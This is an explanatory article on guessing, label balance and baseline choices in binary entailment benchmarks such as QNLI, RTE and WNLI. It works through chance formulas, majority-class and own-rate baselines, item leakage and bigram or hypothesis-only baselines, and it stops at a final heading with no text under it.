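# Guessing and Robustness in Binary Entailment Benchmarks: Chance Levels, Label Balance and Baselines

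## Binary entailment tests and the ways a model can guess

Textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would normally conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. The order matters, since "she bought a red bicycle" entails "she bought a bicycle" but not the reverse. A binary entailment test gives a model many premise-hypothesis pairs and accepts only two answers, "entailment" and "not entailment". Researchers use these tests to measure how well a model handles meaning and whether that ability holds when the data changes.

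With only two possible answers, a model can often be right by luck. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs. Model A answers 92% of them correctly, but only 80% on a second version with unfamiliar text. Model B goes from 53% to 52%. Measured by points lost, B is more robust because it drops by one point and A drops by 12. But B started only three points above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

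### Accuracy, the confusion table and robustness

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the correct label. It lumps together two kinds of success and two kinds of error, which a confusion table keeps apart:

| | Model answers "entailment" | Model answers "not entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label: entailment** | true positive | false negative |
| **Correct label: not entailment** | false positive | true negative |

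Accuracy is the number of true positives plus true negatives, divided by the number of items. The row totals depend only on the test and give its label balance, the share of items with each correct label. The column totals depend on the model and show how often it gives each answer. When a model's answers don't depend on the text, one column is often empty or nearly empty.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is used on later. The new items may come from another genre, other writers or a later year, or they may have a different mix of labels. Some shifts are deliberate, as in adversarial test sets, where items are chosen or altered to make models fail. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under such a shift. It is usually expressed by comparing clean accuracy (on the original test) with shifted accuracy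 (on the changed one), which makes sense only if the model had some competence on the original test.

### How QNLI came out of SQuAD

Three widely used binary tests, QNLI, RTE and WNLI, belong to the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled largely from existing datasets (*GLUE*, 2018). QNLI is built from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One sentence in the paragraph contains the answer to each question.

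To turn this into a two-way test, Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph, then removed pairs in which the question and the sentence had few words in common. The sentence serves as the premise and the question takes the place of the hypothesis. A question cannot be true or false, so in QNLI a pair counts as "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer to the question.

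Pairing alone would have produced an unbalanced test, because a paragraph of five sentences yields one pair with the answer and four without. A model could score 80% on such data by rejecting every pair. Wang and colleagues therefore selected equal numbers of two kinds of cases: those in which the sentence most similar to the question was not the answer sentence, and those in which the answer sentence was the most similar but a distracting sentence came a close second. They measured similarity by comparing averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. This selection brings the labels close to half and half and makes similarity between question and sentence a weaker clue to the answer.

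The dataset card for Hugging Face's *GLUE*, a public copy of the collection, includes an item with the question "When did the third Digimon series begin?" The accompanying sentence describes *Digimon Tamers* as darker and more realistic than the two seasons before it, which implies that *Tamers* is the third series. But the sentence gives no date, so the correct label is "not entailment". A model that relies on shared names may well get this item wrong, because "Digimon" appears in both texts. A model that always answers "not entailment" gets it right regardless of the texts, and one that picks a label by coin toss gets it right half the time. *Attention Flows* (2020) gives an example of an entailed item, in which the question asks what percentage of some farmland grows wheat and the sentence says more than 50%.

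Comparing old QNLI scores also requires checking which release they refer to. The first release had a flaw that let a model solve an easier task than the intended one, and Wang and colleagues replaced it. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) found that the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, gained 1.6 points on the revised test set, and the smaller version gained 0.5.

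### RTE and WNLI

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) combines data from the first, second, third and fifth competitions in an annual series. The texts come from news and Wikipedia. Some of the original datasets had three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, for pairs in which the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "not entailment", so an evaluator cannot tell from the confusion table which of the two a model makes more errors on.

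Hugging Face's example is of the first sort. The premise is a headline reporting that searchers had not yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the hypothesis is nearly the same headline without the "No" and the "Yet". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the correct label is "not entailment". The standard for labeling a pair "entailment" can also be loose. In the positive example in *Attention Flows*, a premise in which Mount Olympus "towers up from the center of the earth" counts as entailing that the mountain is in the center of the earth.

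WNLI derives from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of short passages that test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In one, someone sticks a pin through a carrot and pulls the pin out, and "it had a hole". Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked whether the original passage entails the result. The passage entails "The carrot had a hole" but would not entail the matching sentence about the pin. The test is tiny, and its labels have several irregularities, including a test set in which 65% of the items are "not entailment". In Hugging Face's copy, 0 stands for "entailment" in QNLI and RTE but "not entailment" in WNLI, so a script that reuses the wrong code would report a model's 90% accuracy as 10%.

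The table gives the number of items in each split and, where a source states it, the share of entailed items. The sizes come from Hugging Face and match those in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The percentages for QNLI and RTE come from a thesis, *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), and those for WNLI come from Wang and colleagues.

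| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 104,743 (50.0% entailed) | 5,463 (49.5%) | 5,463 (labels hidden) |
| RTE | 2,490 (50.2%) | 277 (52.7%) | 3,000 (labels hidden) |
| WNLI | 635 (balanced) | 71 | 146 (about 35%) |

Researchers often report development set scores for QNLI and RTE because the test labels are hidden. RTE's development set is much smaller, so its scores are less precise. A single item changes accuracy by 0.36 points on RTE and by about 0.02 points on QNLI.

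### Constant guessers, coin guessers and partial guessers

A constant guesser gives the same label to every item. Its accuracy equals the share of items with that label, so on RTE's development set a model that always answers "entailment" scores 52.7%, and one that always answers "not entailment" scores 47.3%. A coin guesser picks each label at random. With a fair coin, it has an even chance of being right on every item, so its expected accuracy is 50% whatever the label balance. The score on an actual run will be somewhat above or below that. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a two-way test of grammatical judgment in Quebec French, reports random-baseline scores from 37% to 56% across twenty groups of items.

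Many models identify the relation between the two texts in some items and guess on the rest. If a model identifies the relation in a share *k* of the items and guesses correctly on the others at a rate *g*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. When *g* is one half, a model that identifies the relation in half of the items scores 75%. The next table shows the expected answers of four such models on 1,000 items, 500 with each label, assuming that the items they don't guess on are evenly divided between the labels.

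| Model | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Knows half, tosses a coin on the rest | 375 | 125 | 125 | 375 | 75% |
| Knows half, answers "entailment" on the rest | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 75% |

The confusion table separates the last two models, which accuracy does not, but it cannot separate every pair. A model that relies only on a surface cue, and is right on three quarters of the items with each label, would have the same confusion table as the model that solves half the items and guesses the rest at random. Their results would differ only on data where the cue stops working, as word overlap does in the HANS test set. One of the simple neural networks that Wang and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 75.7% on QNLI.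 That score is compatible with solving about half the items and guessing the rest, following a cue throughout, or some mixture of the two.

### Where the tests stand in 2026

When the collection appeared, guessing could plausibly explain many of the scores. The baseline systems of Wang and colleagues scored between 71% and 80% on QNLI, which has plenty of training data, but only 50% to 59% on RTE, which has little. Scores rose quickly, and by May 2019, according to Nangia and Bowman, the best system reached 95.8% on the revised QNLI and 85.1% on RTE. Their human annotators, given brief instructions and 20 practice items, scored 91.2% on the original QNLI and 93.6% on RTE.

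Strong models now score far above chance on entailment, even in specialist fields and without training on the particular test. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) covers MedNLI, a medical entailment test with three labels, on which random guessing would average 33%. Nine of the twelve scores listed for GPT-5, an older model, are above 80%, and the lowest is 42.6%. Researchers still use the old binary tests, mostly to check whether a change to a model has damaged it. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses QNLI and RTE to evaluate models that route each input through only some of their parts. *Diet Your LLM* (2026) lists RTE among the standard benchmarks for work on pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters so that it needs fewer resources to run.

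Near-chance scores still occur. New tests can be hard enough to push scores towards chance. In one set of results in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), accuracy on a deduction task falls from 90% at depth one to 61% at depth nine. Poor prompts can have the same effect if they don't make the two allowed answers clear to the model. Internal probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's intermediate activations, can also score near chance when the layer they read carries no usable signal. Scores well below chance usually need a different explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lowest MedNLI score is 9.4%, which suggests unusable or systematically wrong output.

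Pruned models provide the clearest recent examples of guessing. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) tested several pruning methods on Qwen3-14B. On WinoGrande, a two-way test in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns, the intact model scored 72.8%. With 90% of the parameters removed, the versions that still ran scored between 48.3% and 53.4%. The highest-scoring of these had infinite perplexity, meaning it could no longer predict ordinary text. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues call such results "a lucky guess rather than an informed decision".

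RTE has a similar case, in which the scores match those of a model that always gives the same answer. *$D^2Prune$* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four pruning methods, including its own. With 80% of Llama-3-8B's parameters removed, all four versions scored 52.70% or 52.71%. Always answering "entailment" on the 277 development items gives 146 correct answers, or 52.7%. Four models that still used the text would be very unlikely to agree this closely, though only their individual predictions could prove that they gave a constant answer. The much larger Llama-2-70B still scored between 69% and 74% after losing 50% or 60% of its parameters.

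The same table reports RTE scores of 49.46% and 50.54% for OPT-125M, a very small model. Both are lower than always guessing the more common label would score on these items. Xiong and colleagues treat them as further proof that their method is superior, since the rival methods scored lower still, but at 50% sparsity the lead over the nearest rival, 49.46% against 49.10%, is one item out of 277.

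## Baselines that use only the labels

A constant guesser scores 52.7% on RTE's development set, which is one case of a general formula for any guesser's score on a two-way test. The formula depends on *p*, the share of items whose correct label is "entailment", and *q*, the share of items the guesser labels "entailment".

### The expected accuracy of any guesser

A guesser's answers have nothing to do with the text, so it answers "entailment" at the same rate *q* on entailed items as on the others. Entailed items make up a share *p* of the test, and the guesser is right on a fraction *q* of them, which contributes *pq* to its accuracy. On the remaining 1 − *p* it is right whenever it answers "not entailment", which contributes (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Its expected accuracy is therefore

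*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The same expression equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½). If the labels are balanced, *p* − ½ is zero and every guesser has an expected accuracy of 50%. Otherwise, expected accuracy is above 50% for a guesser that favours the common label and below 50% for one that favours the rare label.

| Guesser | *q* | Expected accuracy, *p* = 0.5 | Expected accuracy, *p* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
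| Always answers "not entailment" | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Matches the label balance | equal to *p* | 50% | 54.5% |
| Answers "entailment" on 80% of items | 0.8 | 50% | 59% |
| Always answers "entailment" | 1 | 50% | 65% |

Language models sometimes give neither of the allowed answers, and most scoring scripts count that as an error. The actual share of "not entailment" answers then has to replace 1 − *q*. A guesser whose output is unusable on 10% of a balanced test has an expected accuracy of 45%, so a score a few points under 50% may only reflect answers in the wrong format.

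### Which claim each baseline can test

The 50% coin baseline suits the claim that a model does better than picking labels at random. That claim is weak on an unbalanced test, since always guessing the more common label scores 15 points above the coin baseline when *p* is 0.65.

The majority-class baseline is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. No guesser can expect to do better, so a model that beats it by more than sampling error must be using something in the items. It is the right baseline for the claim that a model is more accurate than a fixed answer, but a model can score below it and still use the text. For example, if 650 of 1,000 items are entailed and a model answers "entailment" on 390 of those and 110 of the other 350, it gets 390 + 240 = 630 items right. Its accuracy is 63%, two points below the majority-class baseline, even though it answers "entailment" on 60% of the entailed items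 and only 31% of the others.

The own-rate baseline detects this. It tests whether a model's answers depend on the items at all. It sets *q* to the rate at which the tested model itself answered "entailment", here 500 in 1,000, so the baseline is 50% and the model is 13 points above it. This lead equals 2(*t* − *pq*), where *t* is the share of all items that are true positives. In the example, *t* is 0.39 and *pq* is 0.325. For a constant guesser, the lead is exactly zero, however unbalanced the labels are.

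All three baselines are 50% on a balanced test, so evaluators of QNLI rarely need to choose between them. The choice matters on WNLI, on many adversarial sets and on tests with more than two labels. With more than two labels, the general formula multiplies each label's share of the test by the rate at which the model predicts it, then adds the products.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, report all three baselines (uniform guessing, the majority class and each model's own-rate baseline) for models that name the emotion in a speech recording. On sarcastic speech, in which the words and the tone conflict, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 36.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.8% with audio alone. Both beat uniform guessing (10%) but fell short of always naming the most common emotion (39%). Their own-rate baselines were 31.0% and 15.5%. A guesser that gave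 each answer as often as Baichuan did would therefore match most of Baichuan's accuracy, whereas Gemini's answer rates explain only a small part of its lead over uniform guessing.

In another part of the test, reported in the same table, the models read emotionally neutral transcripts without the audio, and the correct answer is always "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, and its own-rate baseline was also 96.6%. When every item has the same correct label, the formula returns the model's accuracy whether it read the transcripts carefully or answered "neutral" regardless of what they said, so a test needs at least two correct labels to show that answers vary with the input. The other models' baselines are up to 1.6 points below their scores, which must come from some detail of the calculation.

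Chen and colleagues also describe the guesser that matches the label balance as the "Bayes-optimal random baseline". This is wrong for accuracy. As the table above shows, when 65% of items are entailed, matching the balance gives 54.5% accuracy, while always answering "entailed" gives 65%.

A model can also score between two baselines. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned a database of grammatical features into multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, which is now old, answered 36.7% correctly. Every model scored above chance, but none beat the majority-class baseline. Arčon and colleagues take this to suggest that the models know broad patterns across languages but lack finer distinctions. They may well be right, but the two baselines can't establish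 this, because a model that favoured common answers without considering the language could also score between them. An own-rate baseline would help to distinguish these explanations. "Chance" is also an average here, because the word-order questions alone have anywhere from 2 to 28 options.

### Choosing the majority label in advance

The majority-class baseline is meant to represent a strategy someone could actually use, which means choosing the label before seeing the test answers. Evaluators should therefore take the majority label from the training or validation data and report its accuracy on the test set. Choosing the label after seeing the test answers guarantees a baseline of at least 50% and noticeably inflates it on small sets. If coin tosses decided the labels of a 71-item set, the size of WNLI's development set, the more frequent label would cover about 55% of the items on average.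 For a set of 277, the size of RTE's, the figure is about 52%, so RTE's 52.7% is roughly what chance would produce if both labels were equally likely.

The choice matters more when the majority label changes. Suppose 65% of the original items are entailed but only 35% of the shifted ones are. A baseline that always predicts "entailment", the majority label in the original data, falls from 65% accuracy to 35%. Choosing the majority label separately for each set gives 65% both times, but the baseline then predicts "entailment" on the original set and "not entailment" on the shifted one. A model that scores 45% on the shifted set is therefore either 10 points above the baseline or 20 points below it, depending on which method is used. The fixed label is the better comparison for a model trained on the original data, since it represents what the model could have learned from label counts alone.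 Reporting the label balance of both sets is still useful because it lets readers work out the other figure.

Sometimes the training data has no majority label. QNLI's training set is 50.0% entailed to one decimal place, and on its development set, always guessing the same label scores 49.5% or 50.5%, depending on the label. The simplest solution is to report both scores.

RTE's early scores show why a results table should include a baseline row. Wang and colleagues describe their tasks as balanced unless otherwise noted, so the majority-class baseline on RTE's test set should be close to 50%. The two weakest of their 17 systems scored 50.1% and 50.4%, which can't be distinguished from that baseline with 3,000 items. The best score, 59.2%, is clearly above the baseline, but a system could expect the same score by solving about 18% of the items and guessing at random on the rest.

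On the development set, two of the 17 systems scored 52.7%, exactly the score for always answering "entailment". On the test set, one of them scored 50.4% and the other 52.7%. Two models that always answered "entailment" would have matched each other on each set, so if the same trained models produced both sets of scores, at least one of them did not always give the same answer.

Knowing the baselines also helps to catch misprints. The RTE and QNLI columns in the development table are almost certainly swapped. The table gives five of the systems RTE scores of 71.5% to 78.4% and QNLI scores of 58.5% to 63.5%, but on the test sets the same five scored 53.1% to 59.2% on RTE and 72.1% to 78.6% on QNLI.

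### WNLI, where the best strategy was not to answer

Always answering "not entailment" scores 65.1% on WNLI's unbalanced test set, or 95 of the 146 items. Because none of the systems they trained did better, Wang and colleagues replaced those systems' WNLI answers with the majority answer. All 17 rows of their results table therefore show 65.1%, which is the baseline's score and not the systems' own.

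Nobody could have learned this majority label from the balanced training set. But the benchmark's website returned a score for each task, so a single submission with the same answer for every example was enough to reveal the test set's label balance. Submitting the majority label could also improve a system's overall ranking, which was based on an average of nine tasks. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) reproduces leaderboard results in which OpenAI's first GPT model has 53.4% on WNLI, while BERT and several others have exactly 65.1%. Submitting the majority label for every WNLI example would have raised GPT's overall score by 1.3 points. According to *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a harder successor to the benchmark, many teams submitted the majority class.

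Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on smaller and smaller samples to see how well it performs with little data. With only 500 training examples, its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.7% on QNLI and from 70.1% to 61.5% on RTE. On WNLI it stayed at 65.1% throughout. BERT had very probably learned nothing from the WNLI training data, so its stable accuracy there is not evidence of robustness. On the subset of WNLI items where all five human annotators agreed, BERT scored 59.3%. If BERT gave every item the same label, the lower score only means that the subset has a different label balance.

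On WNLI's development set, by contrast, models can score far below any guesser. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes the set's items as slightly altered training items with the opposite labels. The labels flip because people write Winograd schemas so that a single word or phrase determines what the pronoun refers to. In the passage about the carrot and the pin, "it" refers to the carrot in "it had a hole" but would refer to the pin in "it left a hole". If one version is in the training set and the other is in the development set, a model that has memorised that "it" means the carrot will get the development item wrong.

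The six systems that Wang and colleagues trained on all the tasks together scored between 9.9% and 32.4% on these 71 items. The lowest score is seven correct answers, and random guessing would do that badly less than once in a trillion attempts. So these models had learned something about the items, and it led them to wrong answers because of the opposite labels. No label-only baseline would reveal this, since the formula assumes that answers and labels are unrelated.

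The systems trained on one task at a time had more normal scores, from 54.9% to 60.6%. For each of these systems, Wang and colleagues kept whichever of three runs had the best development score on the task. This may partly explain the difference, because it favours a run that guesses over one that has memorised. Three of the six systems scored 56.3%, or 40 items out of 71, as did four of the five systems built on pre-trained sentence representations. So many identical scores suggest that these systems gave the same answer to every item.

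Researchers disagreed about whether WNLI was broken. Nangia and Bowman objected that several papers excused poor results by calling the task faulty, although people scored 95.9% on it. They thought WNLI exposed a real weakness in the models of the time, which had few examples to learn from and no simple cues to exploit. Later results largely support them. In May 2019, *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* still reported no model above the 65.1% baseline. *SuperGLUE* credits that work and one other with raising the best score to 90.4% within months by generating additional training data, so the test set could evidently measure progress once models improved. The development set is harder to defend because it penalises memorisation too heavily to be a good guide for choosing between models. Leaving WNLI out of results on the collection is now standard practice, according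 to *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, and that seems reasonable for most purposes. A paper that does include it should at least state how many times the model gave each answer.

### The first QNLI release and answers that leak between items

The problem in QNLI was that one item could help reveal another's label. The same question can appear with several sentences, only one of which contains the answer. A system can therefore compare those sentences, label the best candidate "entailment" and reject the others, without having to decide whether each sentence, judged alone, contains the answer.

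Liu and colleagues' system, MT-DNN, gives each candidate sentence a relevance score for the question, and training raises the answer sentence's score relative to the others. They also trained a single-task version, ST-DNN, which started from the same BERT model and ranked candidates in the same way. Their development scores cover both releases of QNLI, the first of which expired on January 30, 2019.

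| Model | First release | Revised release |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large), judging each pair separately | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| ST-DNN | 96.1% | not reported |
| MT-DNN | 97.4% | 92.9% |

On the first release, a model that otherwise differed little from BERT gained 5.6 points from ranking, and MT-DNN's lead was 6.9 points. On the revised release, that lead shrank to half a point. This evidence is indirect, but it strongly suggests that the first release allowed an easier task, comparing sentences with each other. Liu and colleagues presented the gain as proof of how much problem formulation matters, but it is a measurement error for anyone who wants to know whether a model can judge a single sentence.

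A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every question appears twice, once with the answer sentence and once with a distractor, and a system recognises the correct label of each item with probability *k*. If it judges items separately and guesses at random when unsure, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. If it can compare the two items, recognising either label gives it the other, so it guesses only when it recognises neither, and its accuracy is 1 − (1 − *k*)²/2. With *k* at 0.8, comparing the items raises accuracy from 90% to 98%. Real gains will usually be smaller, because a system that fails to recognise one label in a pair will often fail to recognise the other too.

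Comparing the two sentences in a pair doesn't help a system that can only guess. Its expected score is still 50%, though the score will vary more from run to run because the system gets both items of a pair right or both wrong. The labels in this example are also perfectly balanced, so all the label-only baselines are the same as before. None of them shows that a system with partial knowledge now scores far higher than it should.

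The practice continued after the first release. When *RoBERTa* (2019), a retrained version of BERT, appeared that July, recent leaderboard entries were still treating QNLI as a ranking task, with candidate answers mined from the training set. *RoBERTa* did the same for its test submission but used ordinary classification for its development scores, to allow a fair comparison with BERT. *FreeLB* (2019), a method that trains models on slightly perturbed inputs, also matched items with the same question and labelled the higher-scoring candidate "entailment". It describes such tricks as necessary for high scores on QNLI and WNLI. Test scores from that period may therefore measure performance on an easier task than development scores for the same model, so a gap between them is not evidence of robustness.

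Evaluators can check for this kind of leak without running a model by grouping the items that share a question, premise or passage and counting the entailed items in each group. If nearly every group has exactly one, the model should see only one item at a time. Language models should therefore get one item per prompt, since they could compare items that appear together.

### Measuring the guessing level

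All the baselines so far are calculated, so they depend on the assumptions behind the calculation. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand sensor data from industrial robots, shows how a calculated chance level can mislead. Its questions come in several formats, so it puts the scores on a common scale by calculating (*s* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *s* is the raw score and *E* is the chance level. The result is the above-chance share, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

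For numerical answers, they derived *E* instead of measuring it. An answer earns full marks if it is within a margin of the true value and half marks if it is within twice that margin. They set the margin to one twelfth of the signal's usual range, so that a guess drawn evenly from that range would earn 25% on average. They also ran a non-AI baseline that fits a straight line to the recent signal and extends it. On questions about how a trajectory continues, this baseline reached an above-chance share of 37.2%, which corresponds to a raw score of about 53%, more than double the supposed chance level of 25%.

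The straight line uses the signal, so it is not strictly a guesser, and the 25% may still be correct for someone who picks numbers at random. Robot movements are smooth, so continuing the current trend is an obvious strategy that needs no causal reasoning, and the margin was wide enough to reward it. The developers acknowledge that this inflates every model's score on that level of the test. They kept the margin so that results would stay comparable, and reported the baseline alongside the models.

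That row also changes how to interpret the results at the easiest level. Two older models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, had above-chance shares of 3.2% and 3.6% there, both below the simple baseline's 4.3%. They seem to have some slight ability only when compared with a derived zero.

Deriving the baseline score is much safer on a binary entailment test, because it only requires counting the labels. Running a file of constant answers through the script that scores the model's output is still worthwhile, since it takes a minute and exposes mistakes in the label codes. On QNLI's development set, answering "entailment" throughout should score 49.5%. If the script returns 50.5%, it has the labels reversed.

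## Baselines that use word counts or part of the input

A model can beat the majority-class baseline by relying on single words in the hypothesis, without relating it to the premise. Two kinds of baseline measure how accurate a model can be using such clues. A bigram baseline is a simple classifier that uses only which words and adjacent word pairs (bigrams) occur. A partial-input baseline receives only part of each item, usually the hypothesis without the premise.

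In SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis that is definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and bigrams, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the majority class. On MultiNLI, a later three-label dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the majority class.

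The clues come from shortcuts people take when asked to write hypotheses for a caption. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it or say that everyone is asleep, so "nobody" and "sleeping" point to contradiction. Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". Neutral ones add a detail or a purpose, which makes them longer. Counting each punctuation mark as a word, their median length is nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

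Some bigrams almost determine the label by themselves. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that "nobody is" favours contradiction by 222 to 1 in SNLI. The paper adds one to every count before calculating the odds, so a bigram that occurred 221 times, always with contradiction, would get 222 to 1. The strongest bigram in MultiNLI, "and never", favours contradiction by only 8 to 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) also reports that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occur only with contradiction. But each of these phrases is rare, and a classifier has to combine many of them to reach 67%.

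Tan and colleagues also tried to remove the clues from SNLI's training data. They trained a bigram classifier, deleted the training item whose label it predicted most confidently, updated the classifier and repeated this until 20% of the items were gone. A hypothesis-only model trained on the remainder scored 56%, down from 64%. Deleting 20% at random lowered the score to 59%, so choosing which items to delete accounts for only three of the eight points lost. The 56% score is still far above the 33% expected from guessing.

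### Building a bigram baseline

1. List the words and bigrams in each text and mark which text they come from, so that "nobody is" in the premise and "nobody is" in the hypothesis are separate features. Each feature has the value 1 if it occurs in the item and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Optionally, add cross-text pairs, each combining a word from the premise with a word from the hypothesis. There are a great many of these, so keep only those that occur in at least, say, ten training items. The length of each text and the number of shared words are also cheap to add.
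3. Train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, or fastText on the same training items as the tested model. Use validation data to choose the settings.
4. Score the finished classifier on the clean test set and on the shifted one, without retraining it in between.
5. Repeat the process with only the hypothesis features, then with only the premise features. These are the partial-input baselines.

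A prompted language model may have had no training items for the task, in which case the baseline measures which clues the dataset contains, not whether the model uses them. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, measured such clues in 19 benchmarks for language models, 12 of them two-way. They split each benchmark into training, validation and test items and fitted logistic regression to the words and bigrams of the prompts. The classifiers predicted the answers well on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others. Recording whether a word occurs worked about as well as counting it, but giving less weight to words common across the dataset generally made the predictions worse.

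A small example shows how such a classifier reaches an answer. The premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is playing an instrument". Suppose training has produced these weights, with positive numbers favouring "entailment" and all other features at zero:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for every item | +0.1 |
| Hypothesis contains "nobody is" | −3.0 |
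| Hypothesis contains "instrument" | +1.2 |
| Premise contains "guitar" and hypothesis contains "instrument" | +0.9 |
| **Total** | **−0.8** |

Logistic regression converts a total *s* into a probability of entailment, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Here the total is −0.8, which gives 31%, so the classifier correctly answers "not entailment". If the premise were instead "A guitar lies on an empty stage", a reader would conclude that nobody is playing, and the correct label would be "entailment". But the same features would be present, so the total would not change and the classifier would wrongly answer "not entailment" again.

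The last feature in the table is a cross-text pair. Such pairs let the classifier relate the two texts in a crude way, for example by detecting that a word in one matches a word in the other. It cannot do this without them, because the total is then a number for the premise plus a number for the hypothesis. Both versions are worth reporting, because a model that beats only the version without pairs may have learned little more than word matching.

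### Bigram language models

"Bigram model" can also mean a language model that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the one before it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) uses similar rules, many of which use more than one preceding token, to approximate the predictions of larger models. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the rules match a larger model's top prediction up to 79% of the time.

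A bigram language model given the same prompts as the tested model is pointless as a baseline when the template is fixed. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", the last token is always the colon, so the bigram model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't change from item to item. If it picks the likelier answer, it gives the same answer every time, and its accuracy on a shifted set changes only if the label balance does. Models with longer contexts have the same problem if the context fits within the fixed wording at the end of the prompt.

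### Hypothesis-only scores on two-way tests

SNLI and MultiNLI have three labels, and people wrote their hypotheses for each label on request. Two-way tests vary more. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the majority class on six. Five of the ten are two-way:

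| Dataset | What the items test | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Whether someone or something in an event has a property, such as awareness | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Whether a sentence supports an answer to a science question | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | Whether replacing a word preserves the meaning | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Whether a sentence stays true when an adjective is added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
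| DPR | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The best earlier system on SPR, which used both texts, scored 80.6%. That is 15 points above the majority-class baseline but six points below a classifier given only the hypothesis. On FN+, such a classifier may be relying on bad grammar, since some of the non-entailed hypotheses are sentences like "That is the way the system creations".

On ADD-1 and DPR the classifier gave every item the same label. For DPR, this is probably because the classifier was too weak. The hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", and a person could judge many of them without seeing the premise. The classifier evidently did not learn enough to do this from the dataset's only about 3,400 items.

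RTE hypotheses also contain clues to the label. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, report that a model given only the hypothesis scored 10.5 points above the majority-class baseline. That is about 63% on the development set, which is higher than the test-set score of Wang and colleagues' best early system, which used both texts. Careless wording may not explain the whole gain, since a model may have learned in pre-training that some hypotheses are true.

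### Shallow baselines on QNLI

There seems to be no published bigram or question-only score for QNLI. Wang and colleagues don't give one, and neither Poliak and colleagues nor Elazar and colleagues include QNLI among their datasets. The nearest substitute is the simplest system in Wang and colleagues' results, which ignores word order. It averages the word vectors in each text, and a small classifier compares the two averages. This system scored 72.1%, about 22 points above guessing. The network that scored 75.7% processes the words in order and beats guessing by about 26 points.

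This system has an advantage over a bigram baseline because its word vectors carry information from a large body of other text. It can treat "wheat" and "crop" as related even if they never occur together in QNLI's training data. A bigram baseline might therefore score lower, but measuring the difference would require training one, which takes little time.

Cross-text pairs will probably matter most. A question that begins with "When" is likely to be answered by a sentence that contains a year, so a feature for that combination would help to reject the *Digimon* sentence, which has no date. The question alone should be less useful for predicting the label, because the same question can appear with both labels.

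### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

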